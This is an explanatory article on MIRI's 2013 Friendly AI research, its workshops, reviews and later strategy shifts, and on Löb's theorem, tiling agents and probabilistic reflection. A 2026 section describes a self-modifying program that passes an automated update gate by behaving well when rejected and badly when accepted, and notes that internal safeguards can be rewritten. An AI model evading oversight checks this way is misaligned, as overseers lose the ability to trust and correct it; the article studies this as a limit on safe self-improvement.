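# MIRI's "2013 in Review: Friendly AI Research" and how its results held up

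## What the review claimed and what became of MIRI's plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On 18 February 2014 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published the fourth part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a "personal and qualitative" self-review of the institute's year. It covered Friendly AI research, MIRI's name at the time for technical work meant to make smarter-than-human AI reliably beneficial. Muehlhauser acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as Friendly AI research, and he used Yudkowsky's view for most of the post.

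The year was unusual because MIRI had just changed its focus. Since about 2006 it had mostly done outreach, mainly through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In a strategy post of April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and more into Friendly AI mathematics. It doubted that further outreach had high marginal value, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with more prestige. Mathematics also made it easier for outsiders to contribute. Any mathematician with the right background can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting. Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason in a conversation of October 2013, whose transcript MIRI later published. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling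 the problem, "so our mission: just go do it."

Most of the mathematics in question depends on Löb's theorem. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode sentences and proofs, PA can express statements about its own proofs, and □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of φ" in the system under discussion. The theorem is that if PA, or a stronger system of the same kind, proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ. The sentence □φ → φ expresses trust in the system's proofs of φ, so PA can prove such a sentence only when it can prove φ anyway. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and PA can prove that only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. A proof of ψ would yield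 proofs of both □ψ → φ and □ψ, and hence of φ. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. If PA also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, and therefore ψ. Since ψ has a proof, PA proves □ψ, and φ follows.

### Five workshops

MIRI relied on workshops and on written descriptions of open problems. The workshops grew out of an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers spent a week together and found the core result of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", a paper on systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. This is one of the main results associated with 2013, but according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, only an improved version of the principle dates from that year.

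That improvement came from the three-week April workshop, which had 12 participants, though only five stayed throughout. The plan was to have as many people as possible work on as many problems as possible and see where they made progress. Besides the probabilistic work, Muehlhauser singled out Patrick LaVictoire's framework for programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", an approach to letting a self-modifying system trust its successors.

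Eight people met for a week in July and, by Muehlhauser's estimate, made less progress per day than the April group. Their main result was negative. A probability distribution that learns from examples to become certain of the true Π1 statements, which have the form "every number has such-and-such a checkable property", can give a limiting probability of zero to some true Π2 statements, which have the more complex form "for every number there is another such that...".

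The 11 participants in the September workshop spent a week on decision theory. They extended LaVictoire's framework, made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory (roughly, the view that an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation), and produced new toy problems. MIRI's workshop list, which runs to 2018, still describes these results as "being written up". The entry may just be out of date, but it gives no evidence that the write-up was finished.

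In November, 11 researchers met at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, again for a week, to work on self-reflective agents and on logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that a reasoner knows everything its axioms imply. In December, 13 researchers continued on the same topics in Berkeley. This work led to seven short technical reports. MIRI lists five authors across the seven, with Fallenstein as the sole author of three.

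The workshop attendance figures add up to 55 places, filled by 35 different researchers, so 20 of the places were repeat visits. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 15 of the 35 had a PhD, nine of those in mathematics. Three held a faculty post at assistant-professor level or above, and three were women. An online form brought in 227 non-junk applications between June and the end of the year. MIRI judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those came to a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no prior contact with MIRI. Outside the workshops, Alex Altair published a comparison of decision algorithms on problems where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. MIRI also began a series of posts on naturalized induction, the question of how a reasoner should learn about a world that it is part of.

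### "As much as in all past years combined"

Muehlhauser's main claim was that MIRI had produced about as much public-facing Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000–2012 together, "and possibly more". He offered this as a subjective impression and supported it with two lists. For 2000–2012, he counted a few non-technical works by Yudkowsky, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. For 2013, he counted a short philosophical paper he co-wrote, Altair's paper, the three main mathematical papers, and the seven December reports.

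This is hard to dispute as a count of technical documents, but it is a weaker measure of how much MIRI discovered in 2013, because part of the year's output was older work published that year. The probabilistic result dates from November 2012. Muehlhauser traced early versions of many of the open problems, along with one construction in the paper on self-modifying agents, to work that Yudkowsky did between 2003 and 2009, some of it with Marcello Herreshoff. For both periods, Muehlhauser also excluded research that MIRI had "enabled" but not produced. This left out most of the work on updateless decision theory, which outsiders developed on MIRI's website LessWrong and on a mailing list that began after a 2010 workshop. Counting that work would have increased the output credited to the earlier years.

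The baseline was low because MIRI had not tried to focus on public research before 2013, and Muehlhauser called the result "good but not particularly surprising" for that reason. According to the institute's strategy update of early 2024, MIRI set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and turned to the safety problem only around 2003, which lowers the baseline further.

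Muehlhauser added in brackets that the comparison reverses without the words "public-facing", since Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in 2000–2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders could not check this because the work was unpublished. The remaining claim is that MIRI began to make its mathematics public in 2013.

### Hires, readers and lessons

Muehlhauser assessed the year against three goals: finding people to hire, exposing new researchers to the problems, and making progress on them. The progress has to be judged from the mathematics itself. He was right about hiring. He expected to take on two workshop participants in the first half of 2014, and on 13 March MIRI (2014) announced new staff, among them Fallenstein, who had attended four workshops. *One medical expansion of MIRI*, a LessWrong post with a fuller text, also names Nate Soares, who had worked through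 much of MIRI's recommended course list in time for the December workshop, and Robby Bensinger, who joined part-time to write up open problems.

The five workshops were very effective for recruiting and went on supplying MIRI with staff for years. LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Abram Demski appear as MIRI employees in later workshop lists, and MIRI hired Herreshoff from Google (MIRI, 2017). Soares rose fastest. The Future of Life Institute welcomed him as head of MIRI in May 2015 (*MIRI's New Executive Director*, 2015), when Muehlhauser left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell.

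Exposure is harder to judge. Muehlhauser admitted that it had led to less independent work than he had hoped. Some came later. Jan Leike, who attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013, went on to write a paper with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI that, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, resolved a long-standing open problem in game theory. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Paul Christiano, who attended at least three of the five workshops, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. It would be rash to credit the workshops with either career, since Christiano was already a MIRI research associate and both men made their names with other kinds of research.

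Muehlhauser also drew five lessons. One was to keep operations work away from researchers, even if that meant employing more operations staff than researchers (at the end of 2013 MIRI had four operations people and one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky). This separation broke down in at least one case, since within fifteen months one of the two new researchers was running the organisation.

Another was that MIRI needed more experienced participants, because almost all of those in 2013 were under 30 and had published little. But MIRI filled the next workshop, in May 2014, entirely with people who had attended earlier ones (MIRI, 2014). Six introductory workshops followed in 2015, with newcomers from universities and technology firms. In 2016, a colloquium series drew 14 to 20 people to each of four meetings, from places such as Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and Oxford. The participant lists give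 affiliations but not ranks, so they show that MIRI reached a wider group of people, but not whether that group was more senior.

Muehlhauser also thought that a broad community could do much of the research without calling it Friendly AI, and he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But he thought people made more progress when they had Friendly AI in mind, since someone writing for a mathematics journal can work all day near the important question without addressing it. His last lesson was about communication. The top researchers he approached complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading. Two years later, a large funder sent MIRI's papers out for review, which showed how far MIRI had dealt with these complaints.

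### What the reviewers made of it

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all from 2015–2016. The absence of results from 2013 was partly deliberate, because Christiano was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and older work might have included collaborations with him. The other advisers were Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in the October 2013 conversation, where Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers regarded self-reflection as an important problem and that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy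 staff member who had also taken part in the Oxford workshop, spent about 100 hours on the research agenda.

The public reviews cover three papers. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implements a way for a theorem-proving system to reason about its own proofs. "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" concern logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that the axioms settle but the reasoner has not yet proved or disproved.

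Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, a judgement it called particularly tentative. Reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had articulated the problem of aligning AI with human values early on.

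Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception, the one that reviewers found most impressive as engineering and logic. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and called the writing exceptionally good. The same reviewer noted that nobody had yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program. Both internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems, which one of them expected to be "heuristic reasoners" and not theorem provers. The paper grew out of the 2013 research. It implements a form of Fallenstein's polymorphism idea, one of the three lines of research that had done best in April 2013, and its two authors had met at the Oxford workshop or earlier.

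Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, conceding that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was "particularly compelling on its own". He found them interesting because the simple methods for respecting logical relations between statements and for learning statistical patterns did not fit together. Trying to combine them had led to a much better result, logical induction, which was about to appear. He also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic. He saw logic as the simplest setting in which to study reasoners that cannot work out all the consequences of what they know, and he thought heuristics that approximate an unworkable ideal would probably not work well either. In his view, the real disagreement was over how hard it is to align an AI system without a principled understanding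 of its reasoning, and how much basic research can influence which kind of system comes first.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much more discussion. It expected this whether or not it had made substantial progress, so the prediction's coming true doesn't support either side. A MIRI donor who knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford objected that the graduate-student comparison was unfair. The donor argued that stating a problem in technical terms can be most of the achievement, and that the solutions may then be easy. The donor also argued that a supervisor can speed up work far more easily in an established field than in one that has no foundations yet. This is a reasonable defence of the 2013 papers in particular, because they set out to pose problems, but it doesn't show that they were relevant. The donor also thought that some of MIRI's writing had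 been unclear.

The reviews also count against Muehlhauser's hope that the research could be made palatable to academia. One external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who had also glanced at other MIRI papers, thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and did not find their problems exciting. Soares did not much dispute this description. He wrote that MIRI chose questions that fit awkwardly into established fields because it expected to add more there. That policy is coherent, but it is nearly the opposite of the one Muehlhauser had recommended in 2014.

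In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical about the value of the research, but it now saw a stronger case for a "nontrivial chance" that the research would be of great value.

### From mathematics back to outreach

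By then the topics of the 2013 workshops had become a research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) grouped them under highly reliable agent design, which covered how an agent models a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it handles logical uncertainty, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics they considered tractable, neglected, specific to safety, and unsafe to leave for AI systems to solve.

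Agent Foundations was MIRI's main line of research for only a few years. In May 2016 the institute added an agenda based on machine learning, and in 2017 it moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI then spent two years regrouping.

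In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found the public and policymakers more receptive than they had expected. This almost exactly reversed MIRI's 2013 choice, except that the audience was now governments and the general public rather than potential researchers and supporters. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, disagreed in another footnote because she thought research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, reported the accompanying changes, with Malo Bourgon as chief executive,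 Soares as president, and a new team for technical AI governance. In May MIRI described its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available, given how fast AI was advancing. Management had considered reorienting the team or hosting it as an independent group, and decided against both. Demski, who had first attended a workshop in July 2013, was among those who lost their jobs, and wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Eight years earlier, Open Philanthropy's advisers had qualified their verdict on similar grounds, saying the work would be least useful if powerful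 AI came soon and through deep learning. MIRI did not say that the mathematics was wrong or the problems unreal. In reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of its communications staff said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

MIRI has kept to the new course. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to support others raising the alarm about superintelligence and to work out in detail how governments could halt its development. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A post for the book's first anniversary, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), notes that a congressman had held the book up in the chambers of Congress. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports donations of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz,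 a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Soares, the December 2013 recruit, was still president in October 2026, when Gioino (2026) profiled him for Fortune in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

The older research still has defenders inside MIRI. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but named no particular result. The same employee wrote that a later research push had been the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing.

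## Agents that build trusted successors: the Löbian obstacle

An AI system that can rewrite itself or build a replacement needs a reason to expect that the new version will pursue the same goal and reason correctly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), one of the year's three main papers. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule allows it to build successors with nearly the same design and the same goal, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

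Each of their agents reasons in a formal system T, such as PA with extra sentences describing its surroundings. It may act only after proving in T that the action will achieve its goal or leave a harmless default in place. If it finds no proof, it does nothing, which is harmless by assumption.

In the paper's example, the agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, and $0 if it leaves the registers alone. Anything else loses $1,000. An agent that can prove that 2 and 6 meet both conditions may write them. An agent that can't solve the problem might prefer to build a second agent that is better at algebra and let it write the numbers.

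### Where the parent needs trust

The first agent is the parent and the second is the child, and b → G means "if the child does b, the outcome is acceptable". By reading the child's source code, the parent can prove that the child never does b without first proving b → G. It can also prove that an idle child does no harm. So the parent knows that for any action b the child performs, b → G is provable in the child's system, written □(b → G).

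But the parent needs b → G itself. To derive it from □(b → G), the parent must have □(b → G) → (b → G) for every act b available to the child. These sentences are instances of the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ.

The parent wouldn't need the schema if it worked out in advance that the child would write 2 and 6, but then it would have no use for the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore had the parent reason about the child's actions only in general terms. They named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

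Now suppose the child uses the same system T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. A parent whose system contained the schema for the child's acts would therefore prove b → G for every b. That includes writing 3 and 5, which sum to 8 but multiply to 15, so the parent would have a proof that a $1,000 mistake earns $20. The Löbian obstacle is that a parent needs the schema to approve a child that uses the same system, but having the schema makes the parent unsafe.

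An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can build one that uses T₄, but after five generations the youngest agent has only PA and can't approve any successor of this kind. Starting at a higher level doesn't remove the limit. Logicians can continue the construction past all the finite levels, but an agent at the first infinite level has to build a successor at some particular finite level, and only finitely many generations can follow.

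Each generation also loses mathematical ability, which is the opposite of self-improvement. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones. PA can prove that the player always wins against hydras of any particular height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. PA with its own soundness schema added can prove the general statement.

### Two workarounds

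One way to avoid the countdown would be an infinite sequence of theories in which T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on. The simplest version fails because all the theories have the same form, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ then proves its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

*Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon's report from the December 2013 workshop, gives a neater argument, due mainly to Will Sawin. A circular definition of this kind has only one solution, up to logical equivalence. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, so it is the only solution. Löb's theorem also follows from this uniqueness result.

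Herreshoff repaired the sequence by putting a condition on each axiom. Let ψ(n) say that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The theory Tₙ then consists of PA and the axioms

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), one for each φ,

where □ₙ₊₁ refers to proofs in the next theory. If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n by a mechanical check, so each theory does prove the soundness schema for the next. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The step of raising all the indices at once therefore fails, and the sequence is consistent.

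The drawback is that the theories prove falsehoods. T₀ still proves that if ψ(n) held for every n, the old argument would work and T₀ would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, and so that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent using T₀ can have an endless line of successors, none of them weaker than PA, but it has to believe that ZFC is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

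Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids false theorems. It uses a single theory with a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the added axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. These axioms are trivially true when κ is 0, since the condition then fails. If they are true when κ is n, they are also true when κ is n + 1, so by induction they are true for every value of κ.

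When a child proves an act safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the act is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. An outside observer can take κ to be arbitrarily large, so the guarantee can cover any finite number of generations. But the agent must reason as if its trust might end after an unknown number of steps, and it is unclear what κ would mean to the agent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could build an endless line of successors, accept a result because an equal had proved it, and infer "this holds for every n" from "I can prove this for each n". They also wanted the agent's theory to be one that a rational agent could believe. The two constructions fully meet only the first aim. Polymorphism meets the second and third in a weakened form that depends on κ being positive. The fourth remained open, since one theory denies the consistency of ZFC and the other contains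 a number with no clear meaning.

### The procrastination paradox

The December workshop showed that the false theorems in Herreshoff's construction were not specific to it. Suppose a sequence of agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on share the goal that one of them eventually presses a button. Agent Aₙ reasons in the theory Tₙ, and each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press the button, and presses it only if it finds none.

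Aₙ can reason that if the next agent doesn't press the button, it must have found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that somebody presses it later, and that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. It concludes that the button gets pressed whether or not the next agent presses it, so Aₙ can leave it alone. Since every agent reasons like this, nobody presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood.

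The argument covers any sequence of this kind that arithmetic can define. A commenter objected that it might not apply to other sequences, but an AI system couldn't compute with those. Polymorphism also avoids the paradox, because each act of trust lowers κ by one and the agent can't prove that the remaining value is high enough.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a repair worked out with Christiano. The repair keeps Herreshoff's condition but requires less trust in the next theory. Tₙ is now PA plus the single axiom ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁), where Con(Tₙ₊₁) means only that the next theory proves no contradiction.

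To show that these theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then ψ(n) fails for some smallest n, so the extra axiom of that Tₙ adds nothing and the theory amounts to PA. The theory before it amounts to PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀ in finitely many steps. ZFC can prove that every theory in such a sequence is consistent. Hence ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so could prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can't do unless it is inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent, and the consistency of the other theories follows. The theories are then also sound, because the one axiom each adds to PA is true.

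A Π1 sentence says that a checkable property holds of every number. If the sentence is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify the counterexample and so refute the sentence. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore never proves a false Π1 sentence, so consistency is enough for trust in sentences of this kind. An agent can rely on its successor for a goal such as "the world is not destroyed before time t", for every t, provided that a computer could in principle check each case. The button goal is not covered, because "somebody presses it at some time" is not a Π1 sentence.

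Each theory in the sequence is still weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But the loss is much milder than in the countdown, because from some point on the theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

Later work in logic suggests little room for improvement. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) report in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that no computably listable sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories can have each member prove the next one 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency and also rules out certain false theorems. Łełyk and Walsh ask how far this limit extends to sequences that no computer could list.

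Three other reports from the workshop concern tiling. "Fallenstein's Monster", written up by Soares, combines the repaired sequence with polymorphism to handle goals that are not Π1 sentences. "The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism" shows that the system in the tiling paper only narrowly avoids a known problem, in which an agent takes $5 over $10 because it has proved a misleading statement about the choice it doesn't make. "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism" refutes a conjecture that one version of polymorphism would let agents rewrite themselves without losing strength.

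### Weaver's alternative

The mathematician Nik Weaver responded within the year, and MIRI had him give a tutorial on his paper on the first day of the December workshop. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) begins by showing that one of the tiling paper's aims cannot be achieved. No consistent system of the usual kind that contains PA can always infer "A(n) holds for every n" from "for each n, I can prove A(n)".

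His example takes A(n) to be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that A(n) is provable for every n, because if n is not such a proof, a mechanical check proves A(n), and if it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If the system could conclude from this that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver's remedy changes what permits an agent to act. He adds a predicate meaning "assertible", roughly "backed by a perfect justification". His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse, which would make Löb's theorem apply again. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A. In the register example, the parent could ask a child to prove that 2 and 6 will work, and write the numbers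 once it learns that the child has found a proof, without checking the proof line by line.

This works well for a child that only proves theorems, and Weaver suggested restricting the child to that role. Letting the child act is harder. For that case, he gave each agent its own number, κ₁, κ₂ and so on, each smaller than the one before, and required a proof that success is assertible that many times over. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so the scheme needs nonstandard ones, and the difficulty remains in that requirement. Weaver called the tiling paper's constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and doubted that the problem as posed had a standard solution.

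In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein replied to Weaver's idea of trust between equals with a parable about a mathematician who proves a theorem by citing her advisor's proof. The advisor had cited her own advisor, and so on without end, so everyone has proved the theorem without anyone ever giving an argument for it. This can't happen in a sound system, because each advisor would have to use a weaker system than the student and the chain of advisors would have to end. The parable is a version of the procrastination paradox, with proofs in place of the button.

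### Proof or probability

A more basic objection is that real agents reason by probability. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor doesn't need a proof, so the obstacle might be an artefact of the model. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff partly conceded this. They offered only a crude extension to uncertain environments and left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions. Fallenstein also granted that a realistic AI would need probability to reason about the physical world. The defence, which Soares later gave Open Philanthropy, was that logic is the simplest setting in which the problem appears.

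That defence is reasonable if the problem survives the move to probability, and there is some evidence that it does. According to a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's probabilistic logic and reflective oracles, two later candidates for building tiling agents, both fail the button test. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The commenter added that agents that do press the button are easy to construct, but they don't trust their successors in the way one would want.

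MIRI first extended the proof-based work. In early work from 2014, Soares and Fallenstein showed that certain proof-based agents can tile in any environment that they can prove is well behaved in some basic ways. Later that year, in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares summarised this result and showed that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with a specific structure are one such environment.

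In the paper that Open Philanthropy's reviewers later liked best, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program in which people write proofs that a computer checks. Assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists, they built a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. A sentence provable in the inner logic is true in that model, and their code shows that the sentence means the same thing in the outer logic, so the user can infer φ from "φ is provable". The extra assumption avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem by making the outer system stronger than the inner one. Their version of polymorphism, for systems that replace themselves, needs an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

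A reviewer for Open Philanthropy pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had formalised a proof system but had apparently not built an executable checker for its proofs within HOL, which a self-updating program would seem to need. The published reply agreed with the reviewer's overview and said that Kumar was leading a follow-on project.

Demski eventually lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seemed strong enough and used less suspicious-looking methods. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), he, Hsia and Rapoport proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has no reason to restrict its successor if it expects the successor's choices to be at least as good as those required by any rule it could impose now.

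Part of that expectation is an assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* loosens what is apparently the paper's fifth assumption, which allows the agent no error about what its best future choice will be. If the agent can be wrong by up to ε, the final result is off by at most ε. This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet guarantee tiling. The error must shrink to zero across all the self-modifications the agent could make as it learns, or one of them may still look worthwhile. Demski has since turned to modelling trust between learning systems, where this kind of gradual improvement is the central question.

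### The obstacle in 2026

AI systems now propose changes to their own prompts, code and weights, and people writing about this have returned to the 2013 paper. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists it as an "early draft". In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) cite the obstacle as one of two formal barriers to self-improvement because, they argue, it rules out fully certifying a successor. They settle for approximate trust, based on simulating the successor for a limited number of steps. They also argue that safeguards written into a program that can rewrite itself are never secure from within, so they have to be enforced from outside the program.

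*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the obstacle as related work and proves a different limit, on automated gates such as test suites or AI reviewers that accept or reject proposed updates. No gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and it applies to gates that never prove anything.

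A rule that requires proof, like the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents follow, can avoid accepting any bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. Testing for a limited time makes it computable again whether an update is good, but only as measured by the test score. In one of their constructions, each update makes the program succeed quickly at one more task and fail at another that it used to complete slowly. With ten tasks and a strict time limit, the test score rises from 0 to 5 over five updates while the number of tasks the program can do falls from 10 to 5. Limited simulation of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose could allow the same kind of loss. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this example, though they leave open how fast such losses could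 build up if the system adapted to the schedule.

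## A system that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs

The agents in the tiling paper ran into trouble because they could act only on proofs. Paul Christiano suggested that a system could assign probabilities to statements it can't prove or disprove, including statements about its own probabilities. It might then trust itself more than pure logic allows.

The background to this idea is a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. No consistent system that can express basic arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose such a system had a predicate True, with True(φ) equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma, a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves, would then give the system a liar sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". L would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

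Logicians usually either define truth in a second, richer language or accept that sentences like "This sentence is false" are neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found the second option unsatisfying because, according to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the language cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and many useful self-referential sentences become undefined along with the paradoxes. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", they replaced the language's truth predicate with a probability function P.

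### The reflection principle

P must be coherent, which means that it gives 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, and that P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). Equivalently, one can spread a total weight of 1 over all the possible worlds that satisfy the system's axioms, and let P(φ) be the total weight of the worlds where φ holds.

Ideally, whenever P(φ) = x, the system would also assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) = x". No coherent system can do this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 1, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) = 1", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

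The principle that Christiano and his co-authors adopted is slightly weaker. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system can therefore estimate each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. P(G) can now be 1. The system assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but none of these contradicts "P(G) < 1". If the principle used ≤ instead of <, setting both a and b to 1 would bring back the contradiction.

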